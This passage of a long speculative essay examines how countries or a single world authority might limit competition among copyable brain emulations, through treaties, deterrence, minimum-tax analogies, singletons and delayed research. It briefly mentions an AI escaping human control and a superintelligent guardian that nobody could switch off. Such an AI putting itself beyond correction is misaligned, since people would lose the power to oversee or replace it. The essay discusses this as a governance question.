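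The 64-fold gap appears only if the rule slows growth, rather than causing a one-time loss of output. Suppose a law reserves 30% of runtime for leisure and cuts output by 30%. If growth comes from inventions that the country would make or borrow anyway, it stays 30% poorer than its rival but falls no further behind. If growth comes from building more computers, the country has 30% less to reinvest, so its economy doubles 8.4 times a year instead of 12, and its rival's economy is 12 times larger after a year.

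The country with the leisure law could keep up with the other by saving more. If both had been investing half their output, it would now have to invest 71%. Out of every 100 units it used to produce, it would have 20 left for everything else, compared with 50 before.

An economy that doubles every month probably has to grow mainly by building hardware and copying workers, so the more damaging case seems more likely. A fixed quota on copies would slow growth even more, because extra machines add less and less when there are no extra minds to use them. A government worried about its rivals would have to let the quota rise with the economy.

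### Whether the slower country could catch up

Countries that are behind can often grow faster than the leader, because copying an invention is easier than making one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) finds this the most convincing objection to the idea that a country that led in AI could end up producing more than 99% of world output. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by adopting existing technology. To prevent other countries from catching up this way, a leading country would have to stop its own firms from selling products that foreigners could take apart and learn from. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself.

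A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought secrecy would be easier once AI systems did the important research, because no human would know anything worth leaking. Even a small nation with a long enough head start could then pull ahead, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Emulated researchers, like human ones, might still leak secrets, though an employer could run them on computers with no outside connection.

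In any case, borrowed inventions would not close the gap that Shulman describes. The unregulated country's advantage comes from running its workers without rest or limits. Its rivals already know how to do that, and they would have to do it too in order to catch up.

Trade might help them more. In Forethought's model, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, and countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. A country with a quarter of world output would therefore fall behind a bloc containing everyone else. The same model gives a rough test for a treaty on emulations. If the treaty's rules halve growth at any given size, its members keep pace only if their combined economy is at least twice as large as the economy outside, or two-thirds of the world total. If growth doesn't rise with size, a large membership wouldn't offset the slower growth caused by the rules.

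*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated two competing blocs, one with a head start in AI of 3 to 24 months. In 20% to 24% of the runs, depending on the head start and on how quickly investors responded, the gap tended to close. In 39% to 62%, the leader was at least 100 times richer after 20 years. Sytsma drew the settings at random from very wide ranges to see what was possible, so these percentages aren't forecasts. A 100-fold gap over 20 years requires about 26 percentage points of extra growth a year. The two economies in the example above would reach a gap that large in just over 13 months.

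A country with a much larger economy doesn't always control smaller ones. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but Assadi notes that its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its output would suggest. A strict country whose economy fell 64-fold behind might remain safe if it could do enough damage to any attacker.

Shulman gives a reason to doubt this. In his example, either of two powers could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. That would deter individuals who fear death, but it might not deter a superorganism, which could replace the lost members once it had built new hardware. An economy that doubles monthly makes up a 90% loss in a little over three months. To deter a superorganism, the threat would have to endanger something it can't replace, such as every saved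 copy of its members, and the superorganism would presumably hide some of those copies.

### Three ways out

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks three things could prevent it. A world government could ban profitable but unwanted practices. States could coordinate strongly enough to stop them without a common government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors.

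If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(*E*) ≥ P(no *G*) × P(no *C* | no *G*) × P(no *D* | no *G* and no *C*)

*E* is an evolutionary future, *G* a world government, *C* strong coordination between states and *D* a strong defensive advantage. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that states then fail to coordinate strongly, and a 50% chance that there is then no strong defensive advantage. Since 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, this person should think an evolutionary future is at least 21% likely. The probability could be higher, because a world government might form and not limit competition.

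Assadi argues that ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence, though he doesn't recommend particular numbers. To get the product below 1%, someone would have to be nearly certain of one way out, or about 78% confident of each in turn, given that the earlier ones had failed.

The weakest assumption behind the 21% figure is that unrestrained competition is certain to lead to an outcome people would not have chosen. If there is an even chance that it leads to one they would have chosen, the figure falls to about 10%. The figure also assumes that humanity survives long enough for competition to determine the outcome. With a 10% chance of extinction first, 21% becomes 19%.

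### Why states might fail to agree

People sometimes manage a shared resource without a government forcing them to. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot, and each boat moved along one spot a day. They enforced the system themselves, which was practical because anyone who found another boat in his spot knew that someone had cheated.

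States that wanted to limit copying would have more trouble. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why two rational states would fight a war when both could save lives and money by settling in advance. One obstacle is private information, which is what each side knows about its own strength but can't safely reveal. For example, if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack, it might make them easier to attack. A country negotiating a copy quota would want to know how many trained minds and idle computers the other side had in reserve, and the other side would have good reasons not to tell it.

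The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would win a war 60% of the time, so they give it 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources make it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more later. A treaty on emulations has the same problem. If both countries agree to double only every two months and one secretly keeps doubling every month, the cheater is 41% larger than its partner after one month and eight times as large after six.

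Assadi discusses several devices that might help, including zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country might use one to keep its declared computers' work secret while showing that they had stayed within their runtime limit. The proof would not cover undeclared computers, so the other side would still need something like Shulman's joint inspection teams. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show that they meant what they said, but today's are poor, and Assadi warns that technology may help deceivers more than honest negotiators.

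Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for holding countries to an environmental treaty. Each country would deposit a large sum when it joined and lose the money if it broke the rules. The deposit has to outweigh the gain from cheating. If output is proportional to wealth, a month of undetected cheating in the example leaves a country 41% richer than it would have been, so the deposit would need to be worth about 41% of its wealth. No government is likely to hand over that much. If inspectors caught cheating within a day, a deposit of about 1.2% would be enough. Someone would still have to hold the money. Cryptographic escrow could replace a trusted banker, but Assadi says people now use it mostly for ransomware and other crimes.

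Rival states might also build robots together to enforce a treaty automatically. Each would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design, which is hard even when experts can read all the code. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, entrants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads before a country dismantled them, with a concealed flaw so that it looked correct but accepted fake warheads. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object containing very little nuclear material counted as a warhead. A program that measured the runtime of copyable minds could hide a similar flaw.

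Wealth might make agreement easier, because people who already have plenty gain less from taking their neighbours' share. Assadi points out that this depends on present human psychology, which could change. If selection favours copy families that reinvest everything they earn, a rich emulation economy may contain few decision-makers who feel they have enough.

### Holding out behind strong defences

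A society that nobody can conquer can limit competition among its members without other societies' agreement. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farmers had taken over the nearby continents, because farmers' boats couldn't reach them. Some still live that way. A country of emulations could likewise keep its short working weeks if attackers would lose more than they gained.

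How long this protection would last depends on the kind of defence. Suppose an attacker needs an economy 1,000 times larger than the defender's to win. The unregulated country in the 64-fold example would pass that point in 20 months. While the gap is still widening, a defensive advantage of this kind only delays the point at which the attacker could win. The protection could become permanent if the faster-growing country ran out of resources for growth before it was strong enough to attack. Distance might also protect a society, as it did the Andamanese. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

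Assadi describes a strategy in which a group that values leisure could work as hard as its competitors for as long as it had to, claim territory, and begin living as it wished once it was out of danger. The group would need to care more about the distant future than about present comfort, and to keep wanting leisure while selection favoured its most driven members.

Even perfectly secure borders protect only what a society already owns. Bostrom warns that competitors focused on growth could take the resources of space without robbing anyone, because nobody owns them yet. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A slow-growing country could therefore keep its laws and territory while its neighbours claimed nearly everything beyond Earth.

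### Evidence from labour standards, ozone and corporate tax

Researchers have looked for a similar race among countries over labour standards for human workers, with mixed results. In a 2007 study of developing countries, Layna Mosley and Saika Uno found stronger collective labour rights where foreign firms had invested more, but weaker rights where trade made up more of the economy. In 2009, Mosley, Brian Greenhill and Aseem Prakash found that countries tended to have stronger labour rights if they exported to places where those rights were strong. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati reported in 2013 that a country's labour standards tended to fall when other countries' standards fell, and that this effect was stronger in enforcement than in written law.

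Trade can therefore raise standards as well as lower them, at least while the strict countries are important customers. The finding about enforcement is more worrying for a treaty on emulations, because a government could sign it, pass the required laws and then inspect very little.

The most successful example of coordination that Assadi mentions is the campaign against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted them, and every country eventually joined. One reason was that the treaty barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and later extended the ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out would lose those markets. Rich members also helped poorer ones pay for the change, and chemical companies were developing substitutes, so joining was fairly cheap.

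Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided this was impractical. Nearly everything emulations produce would pose the same problem, because a buyer can't tell from a legal contract whether the emulation that wrote it had any time off. CFC violations could at least be detected in the air. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of one banned chemical had risen after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. They published the first findings in 2018. A country running forbidden copies would release only heat, and a six-year delay in detecting them would be far too long.

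The global minimum corporate tax deals more directly with countries that gain by undercutting others. In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed that multinational companies with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% wherever they operate. If such a company books €100 million of profit in a tax haven that charges 5%, its home country can collect the missing €10 million. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates may be able to. The company pays €15 million either way, so the haven loses nothing by raising its own rate to 15% and collecting the €10 million itself.

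Many low-tax countries have adopted the global minimum tax on multinational companies. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) discusses a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Saudi Arabia will introduce its own version in January 2027 (Ata, 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*). More than 60 countries and territories now apply the rules, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*.

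The first results suggest that a common minimum tax need not drive business away. The OECD (2026), the group of mostly rich countries that organised the agreement, found that affected companies paid higher tax rates in the first year, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. Reuters reported that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion ($90 billion to $124 billion). According to Business Standard, the OECD had once predicted $220 billion a year. Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, argues that the costs are strikingly large for such modest revenue.

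Countries also made concessions to the agreement's most powerful opponent, the United States. It withdrew in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-up to American companies, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. A year later, the 147 members of the wider tax forum adopted a compromise that exempts American groups from a country's top-up tax on profits earned outside that country. The groups must still pay a country's own top-up tax on profits earned there, EY (2026) notes. India and China have not yet followed through on their commitments, according to Retail Banker International. Speck asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives and looser regulation instead of low rates.

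A treaty on emulations could use a similar top-up. If members guaranteed emulations 30% leisure, they could add a 43% charge to emulated work bought from non-members, to match what the rule costs their own employers. Foreign employers would then gain nothing in members' markets by denying their copies rest, and their governments might prefer to adopt the rule or collect the charge themselves. But the charge would apply only to work sold to members, so a non-member's domestic economy could keep growing without it.

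An outsider would soon outgrow the members, so losing them as customers would matter less and less to it. If a country with 10% of world output stayed out and doubled its output every month while the members doubled theirs every two months, its output would match their combined total in a little over six months. A country with 1% would take just over 13 months.

Governments have never moved that fast. They took three years to go from agreeing on the minimum tax to first collecting it, longer than the year or two that Hanson guesses the whole era of emulations would last. Members would have the most influence over an outsider early on, while it still needed to import hardware. Forethought points out that no country can make advanced chips alone without a large short-term loss of output, so refusing to sell chipmaking machines could slow an outsider far more than a charge on its lawyers' work.

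## A single world authority

Bostrom thinks nobody could control selection for long while unregulated rivals remained. He concludes that control would require a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom (2005) says in *What is a Singleton?* that it must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

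World government is only one way to meet this definition. A democratic world republic would count, as would a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. An emulation who enhanced herself until she dominated the world would also count. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

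Bostrom counts even a moral code with no ruler behind it as a single world authority. Such a code could tell people to favour those who follow it over those who don't. Once enough people followed it and could spot violations, everyone else would gain by joining. If the code limited copying, nobody would rent a computer to an emulation who made forbidden copies.

A code can enforce itself without being good for anyone, though it may sound gentler than a world state. In a thought experiment from Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, retold in a reply on the blog Nintil, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Nobody wants the shocks, but people who expect others to obey have a reason to obey too, and there is no tyrant to overthrow. According to the reply, Alexander is too pessimistic because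 he assumes that people are wholly selfish. Some people do risk their lives to defy cruel rules, although people that defiant might also break a good code.

### Why Bostrom thinks nothing less would work

Bostrom's argument has five steps:

1. If nobody intervenes, competition will eliminate eudaemonic agents or leave them with far less than they could have had.
2. Nobody can stop other kinds of mind from arising, so a society has to change which ways of life pay.
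3. Changing this lowers output, so a power that does it alone loses ground to powers that don't.
4. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can afford the lost output.
5. A singleton can also stop rivals from growing up inside it.

Bostrom argues that if competition would end this badly, only a singleton could prevent it, but he doesn't claim to know that it would. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Alexander in *Moloch*, points out that a process that optimises for one thing need not destroy everything else people value. His example is a democratic election, which may reward candidates for looking good on television and still remove some incompetent ones. If competition among emulations destroyed only part of what people value, less drastic measures than a singleton might protect that part.

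A critic could also argue that something short of a singleton might work. Assadi's alternatives to world government were strong coordination between states and a strong defensive advantage. Bostrom counts a stable alliance as a singleton, so some of this coordination would qualify. But a treaty that covered only copying would not, because it would leave taxes and territory to its members. It might still be enough if every state joined and inspections worked. A country that nobody could conquer would be a clearer exception to the need for a singleton, at least for the resources it already owned.

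Bostrom describes how some eudaemonic agents might survive without a planned singleton. He expects a general war over resources to produce shifting alliances that mix eudaemonic agents with others. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves to an alliance permanently, perhaps by letting their allies scan them and control their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a place on the winning side, and their allies could never betray them. The winning alliance would in effect be a singleton. Bostrom would rather create one directly, since the war would waste lives and wealth and might kill everyone.

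Keeping rivals from emerging inside a singleton may be the hardest step. If one emulation in a million evaded a copy quota and her copies doubled every week, they would equal the rest of the population in 20 weeks, provided they could find the hardware. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, predicted that some uploads would learn to prey on others even if the computers' owners forbade it. Any that stumbled on a successful method would gain an unstoppable advantage.

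Selection could also occur among the authority's own officials. If departments that got more done received bigger budgets, and used them to copy their staff, the most driven officials would come to run the authority. To prevent this, it would need a quota on copies of its own staff.

Distance would also make the singleton's laws hard to enforce. If settlers 100 light years away began copying without limit, Earth would learn of it a century later, and any response would take at least another century to arrive. Bostrom suggests giving all settlers a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to all their descendants. The singleton could postpone widespread space settlement until it knew how to do this. A government that can instill this desire in settlers could presumably instill it in people at home too.

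### What it would do from day to day

Under a mild singleton, an emulated lawyer might notice the world authority only when she wanted to make a copy of herself. She would apply to a registry, which would check whether her family had room under its quota and issue a permit if it did. Her local government would handle almost everything else.

Bostrom thinks a ruling machine could be almost unnoticeable in daily life, intervening only to protect a few background conditions such as security. A singleton, or single world authority, could steer selection with the taxes and bans he proposes, limit what non-eudaemonic minds can own, or guarantee everyone's property rights. He sees no need for it to forbid experiments, since it could intervene later if one went badly.

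But enforcing a few laws can require a lot of surveillance. Once the hardware to run a mind fits in a cupboard, inspectors have to search homes to enforce even one law, such as a copy quota. People might fail to notice Bostrom's machine only because they didn't realise it was monitoring them.

Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders. This could restart the competition that the singleton was meant to end. A region that abolished leisure and reinvested everything would outgrow its neighbours, as an unregulated country would. The authority could prevent this by fixing each region's share of energy and territory. The region without leisure could then produce more from its own share but couldn't acquire anyone else's.

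The authority would have to limit population permanently. In *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom treats control of population growth as a condition of lasting plenty. He estimates that settling space would increase resources roughly with the square of time. At that rate, if the population grew by only 1% a year, resources per person would increase for 200 years and then decline, falling to less than 1% of their peak by year 1,000. Growth of 0.1% a year would only delay the peak to year 2,000.

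People can stay rich indefinitely only if population growth eventually slows almost to nothing. Human parents might choose to slow it, but among copyable minds a single family that refused would be enough to keep the population growing. Even a world authority with very limited powers would therefore need permanent control over who may make a copy.

### A trusted guardian

Alexander wants to give such control to a guardian. He calls uncoordinated competition "Moloch." In a passage reprinted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he describes competitors who can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest have to do the same or fail. Eventually everyone has about the same relative position as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. If one family of lawyers gave up music to work longer hours, the others would have to give it up too, and none would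 end up with more clients.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, considers authoritarian rule as a way to limit competition. He concludes that a society run that way probably could not compete with unconstrained foreign ones. His solution is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He is thinking of a superintelligent machine, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the Gardener could also be an enhanced emulation whom people trusted.

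Such a guardian would have some advantages over a human government. It wouldn't have to win elections or satisfy donors, and it could apply the same rules for as long as it lasted. Assadi explains why an artificial mind might keep its goals for a very long time. Error correction could protect a precise record of them, the mind need not age or die, and if its goals did drift, someone could reset it to an earlier state. A guardian without competing departments would also avoid selection among officials.

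Alexander admits that giving one power control over everything means "you risk Stalin". Carlsmith, in an essay on the dangers of wanting too much control, observes that Alexander seems willing to take that risk by the end. Carlsmith notes that people find a bid for power easier to accept from someone who shares their values, and that each person tends to trust their own values most. Supporters of a guardian could therefore agree on the need for one and still fight over whose values it should have. Carlsmith also points to the traditions of pluralism, individual rights and checks and balances, which people developed partly in response to rulers like Stalin. A theory that describes politics only as agents with different goals competing for power can obscure the value of those traditions.

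Hughes raised a more practical objection in his debate with Hanson. Another participant, Russell Wallace, had proposed that an AI in control of the world divide it into regions that could not interfere with one another. As Hughes understood the plan, uploads would live in one region and ordinary humans in another. Hughes answered that outsiders sometimes have good reason to interfere, for example when a country violates human rights, and that someone would have to decide when to allow it. He said the AI would be a "benevolent monarchy (cross your fingers)" unless people could replace and control it, which would make it part of a global democracy.

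Some arrangements fall between these two. A guardian might have no power to change its own rules, while a four-fifths vote of the world's copy families could replace it. But the harder it is to replace, the closer it comes to being a monarch, and if it is easy to replace, a majority that wants to copy freely can remove it. Hughes's dilemma still applies in this weaker form, and a democratic guardian would protect eudaemonic agents only while most voters wanted it to.

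Choosing a guardian is also harder than choosing one of Shulman's copied inspectors, because nobody can switch off a guardian strong enough to be a singleton. A dishonest candidate might pass the tests for either job, but officials can switch off an inspector who turns out badly.

### Tyranny with nowhere to escape to

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian states have had trouble lasting because leaders die and their successors often believe less in the system. After Stalin died, Khrushchev denounced him, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping opened China's economy. In a passage on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state falls behind its rivals if it shuts out foreign influence, but its future leaders lose faith if it lets that influence in. He therefore considers the two great dangers to be any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and any movement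 towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

The ruler of a singleton of emulations need not age, and the police could restore an assassinated dictator from a backup. If the ruler wanted a successor, a recent copy would share the ruler's beliefs. Surveillance would also be easier because officials could inspect minds directly. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable.

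In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He raises this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. He admits these figures involve guesswork. In a post on Econlib (2008), he warns that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks might be preparing the way for a worse risk.

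The law professor Ilya Somin reaches a similar conclusion. Writing for the Cato Institute, he argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it, and that it would worsen the problem of voters knowing too little to judge their leaders. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he guesses that even if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%, but he thinks the consequences would be terrible enough for the risk to matter anyway.

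It would be even harder for an emulation to leave than for a human to flee a dictatorship, because the emulation would need a computer wherever she went. If every legal computer required a permit from the singleton, officials could stop her without chasing her.

Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, accepts that government is dangerous but thinks its absence is dangerous too. He recalls arguing for world government in a 1978 college application essay and says he has never really changed his mind. Besides limiting copying, a single world authority could prevent arms races between states and a race to seize the resources of space. These benefits might justify a larger risk of tyranny than a copy quota alone would.

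### Decay without rivals

Hanson worries that a world government would decay as it aged. Old organisations, like old software, tend to accumulate rules and habits that make them harder to change. Newer rivals usually replace them, but a world government would have no rivals.

Bostrom writes that when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may eventually reach it, and better-run societies may inspire its citizens to reform it or rebel. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton. A reader commenting on a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias predicts that a single government formed for stability would end in stagnation, with those at the top extracting what they could. The reader cites the fifteenth century, when China stagnated while Europe's competing states were on their way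 to dominance.

Decay would at least make permanent tyranny less likely, because a government that had forgotten how to maintain its surveillance system wouldn't last a thousand years. The two dangers could occur together only if the police kept working while everything else deteriorated, which might happen if officials regularly reloaded the police from one saved state.

A decaying singleton could also fail at its main job. Suppose engineers invent a new processor and the authority takes three years to add it to the register. Copy families that used the processor could grow outside the quota during that time, and they might be strong enough to resist the authority by the time it acted.

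### Fixing the wrong values

A singleton with good intentions might still enforce a mistake everywhere. Hanson counts the lives that a copy quota prevents as a loss, but Hughes doesn't. A singleton with one quota would have to choose between these views for everybody, while separate countries could try different quotas and see how people fared. If the singleton adopted Bostrom's tax and subsidy, it would also need an official test for consciousness, and a bad test could classify conscious minds as unconscious in every country.

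The past gives little reason to expect that today's values are free of serious errors. A single world authority formed in 1700 would probably have protected slavery. If its rulers had been able to copy themselves, abolitionists could not have relied on those rulers eventually dying and being replaced.

Creating a singleton later would give people more time to learn about emulations, since an early one would make permanent the opinions of people who had little experience with them. But Assadi warns that competition can change people's values before anyone stops it. After years of unrestricted copying, most voters might come from families that had prospered by giving up leisure, and their singleton would protect the way of life they preferred.

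### Limited powers and reversible rules

Defenders of a singleton can answer some of these objections by proposing limits on its powers. A charter might let the authority regulate copying and stop wars but forbid it to censor speech or read private thoughts. By definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so no outside court or army can make it obey the charter. Its own parts would have to enforce the limits by checking one another.

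Suppose five separate bodies must all agree before the authority can cut off anyone's runtime, and each has a 20% chance of falling under one faction's control in a given century. If these chances are independent, the faction has only about a 0.03% chance of controlling all five. But it has a 67% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to protect an illegal workforce by blocking any action against it. If three votes out of five are enough, the faction has about a 6% chance of being able to force or block a cutoff. Staffing all five bodies with copies of one mind would undo most of the protection, and the chance of tyranny could be close to 20%.

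The authority would also have to become safer over time. If a good singleton has a 10% chance of turning bad each century, and a bad one never reforms, it has only a 35% chance of staying good for a thousand years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every century, it has about an 81% chance of never turning bad. Bostrom proposes something similar for settlers that a singleton sends into space: checks on their loyalty would improve with technology until the chance of defection approached zero. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could go through ten centuries of politics in one calendar year, so the improvements would have to come quickly.

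Reversible rules could help with mistaken values. A legislature might make every copying law expire after a set time unless voters renewed it. But even a short lapse in a copy quota could be disastrous. If a family of 1,000 doubled every day, it would have more than a million members after ten days. The government couldn't restore the old quota without archiving or ending most of them.

Starting with a strict quota and relaxing it gradually would be safer, since a government can permit more copies at any time. However, the strict quota would mean fewer lives and less output. Existing copies might also vote to keep it because it kept their wages up.

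Governments might also use the kind of overseer that Bostrom suggests for emulations who alter themselves. Before a major reform, a singleton could archive copies of a thousand randomly chosen citizens, wake them ten years later, and let them reverse it. The copies would remember what people had hoped the reform would achieve and could compare that with the results. But if they kept this power indefinitely, they would impose the founding generation's values on everyone who came later, so their authority would have to expire.

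A well-designed singleton would stop foreign competitors from undermining a leisure law or a copy quota, but officials would still have to find hidden copies and decide which minds were eudaemonic.

Whether a singleton would be worth creating depends partly on how bad the alternative is. The figures used earlier to illustrate Assadi's argument imply a 30% chance that competition determines the future if no world government forms. If that would be as bad as Caplan's thousand-year tyranny, and a singleton would certainly prevent it, then Caplan's 25% risk of tyranny is slightly better. But if there is an even chance that competition leads to an outcome people would have chosen, the risk without a singleton falls to 15%, making the singleton more dangerous.

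The 30% comes from invented figures and the 25% is a guess, so comparing them can't settle the question. Caplan's estimate was also for governments in general. The risk of permanent tyranny would probably be higher in a world ruled by minds that can be copied and restored from backups, unless the checks on their power had improved as much as their ability to keep it.

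## Delaying or staging the arrival of emulations

Registries, treaties and a world authority would take years to set up, but an emulation economy might double every month. Governments could try to gain time by delaying emulations. The simplest way is to ban the emulation of people. A milder policy would slow the research until institutions were ready. Governments could also admit emulations in stages, perhaps starting with a hundred minds running at human speed with no copying allowed, and relax each limit only after emulations had met some condition.

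In his 2006 debate with Hanson, Hughes said that if emulations made the economy double every couple of weeks, he would want strong regulation to slow the change. At that pace, the economy would grow about 8,000 times larger in the six months a legislature might take to pass a law. If regulation stretched the doubling time to two years, the economy would grow by only 19% in those six months.

Hughes also thought that nobody had good answers to some basic questions about copies' rights, which he saw as a reason to phase in copying cautiously. He compared unrestrained copying to an AI escaping human control, with a crowd of self-copying egos in place of one machine. But he didn't want a ban, and he hoped better policies would keep voters from demanding one.

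He didn't explain how a government would slow an economy that was already doubling every two weeks. Acting before the first emulation exists would be easier because the field is tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting overlapping research areas.

### How close emulation is

The largest complete wiring diagrams come from fruit flies. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes one, published in September 2026, that covers more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. An earlier map of a female fly's brain covers about 140,000.

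| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Whole nervous system | Crawls in a simulated body, can't learn |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, plus the nerve cord in males | Walks and grooms, can't learn |
| Mouse | 70 million | None; one cubic millimetre partly traced | Whole cortex at rest |
| Human | 86 billion | None; one cubic millimetre partly traced | All neurons, with mostly guessed wiring |

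The walking fly comes from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body in March 2026. It can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring diagram shows how many connections join two neurons but not how strong or fast each one is. After the male fly's map came out, people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing computer games. Mineault looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of them didn't show a brain model turning what it sensed into movement. One fly could play only a single track of the game Beat Saber.

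The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the entire mouse cortex, run on a Japanese supercomputer. The human model in the table is from Fudan University in China. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says that it used 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 of real speed for about five minutes of brain time. Its makers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

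Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years. With enough money, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data and without anyone's memories. There would then be no single original whose consent a law could require, and no trained lawyer for an employer to copy.

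### Computers that get cheaper during the wait

A ban on emulation doesn't stop computers from improving. Suppose running a mind costs $1 million a year today, a human lawyer earns $200,000, and hardware costs halve every two years. A firm with $1 billion could run 1,000 minds for a year. After a ten-year ban, each mind would cost about $31,000 a year, much less than the lawyer earns, and the firm could run 32,000 of them.

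Without the ban, emulated lawyers would exist for nearly five years before they cost less than human lawyers. Human lawyers' pay would then fall with the price of computers, reaching about $31,000 at the end of the tenth year. With the ban, their pay would stay at $200,000 for ten years and then drop to about $31,000 as fast as firms could start copies, perhaps in a few months instead of more than five years.

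Hanson argued in 1994 that a sudden transition to emulations would be more likely to cause military and social upheaval than a gradual one, and he expected it to be less equal. If emulation starts while computers are expensive, laboratories may scan dozens of people before any copy is cheap enough to hire, and those people can compete on similar terms. If it starts after computers become cheap, copies of the first person scanned could fill a profession before the second person's emulation is ready. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* (2026) estimates that preparing a brain with chemicals takes several weeks, however much equipment a laboratory has. If the first emulation used the cheaper hardware to run 32 times faster, a four-week lead would give it about two and a half years of extra experience.

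Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. He concluded that anyone who wanted a fairer transition should, if anything, speed up emulation research. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also think emulation would broadly be safer if it came sooner, because processors would still be slower, making its effects more gradual.

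Human lawyers might still prefer the ban. In the example, a lawyer who kept working would earn about $580,000 more over the ten years under the ban than without it, or nearly three years' pay, although clients would bear the cost. Hanson's argument is a good reason to expect a delayed change to be rougher, but it doesn't follow that workers would lose by waiting.

The slow pace of brain science may already be having the effect that Hanson feared from a ban. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent. If that price halved every two years, it would be about $20 by 2048. On Schons's timetable, the first human emulation would then cost less per hour than most lawyers, even without a government delay. A ten-year ban would lower the price further, to about 60 cents. For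 a gradual start, researchers would have to finish before about 2041, when an hour would still cost $200.

### When waiting would help

If hardware improved more slowly than in this example, with costs halving only once in ten years, a ten-year ban would double the number of copies a firm could afford instead of multiplying it by 32. Chip progress might slow for physical reasons, or because a government taxed or limited it. But a limit on chips would raise the cost of everything else people do with computers, from weather forecasts to drug design, so it would be a much larger intervention than a ban on emulation.

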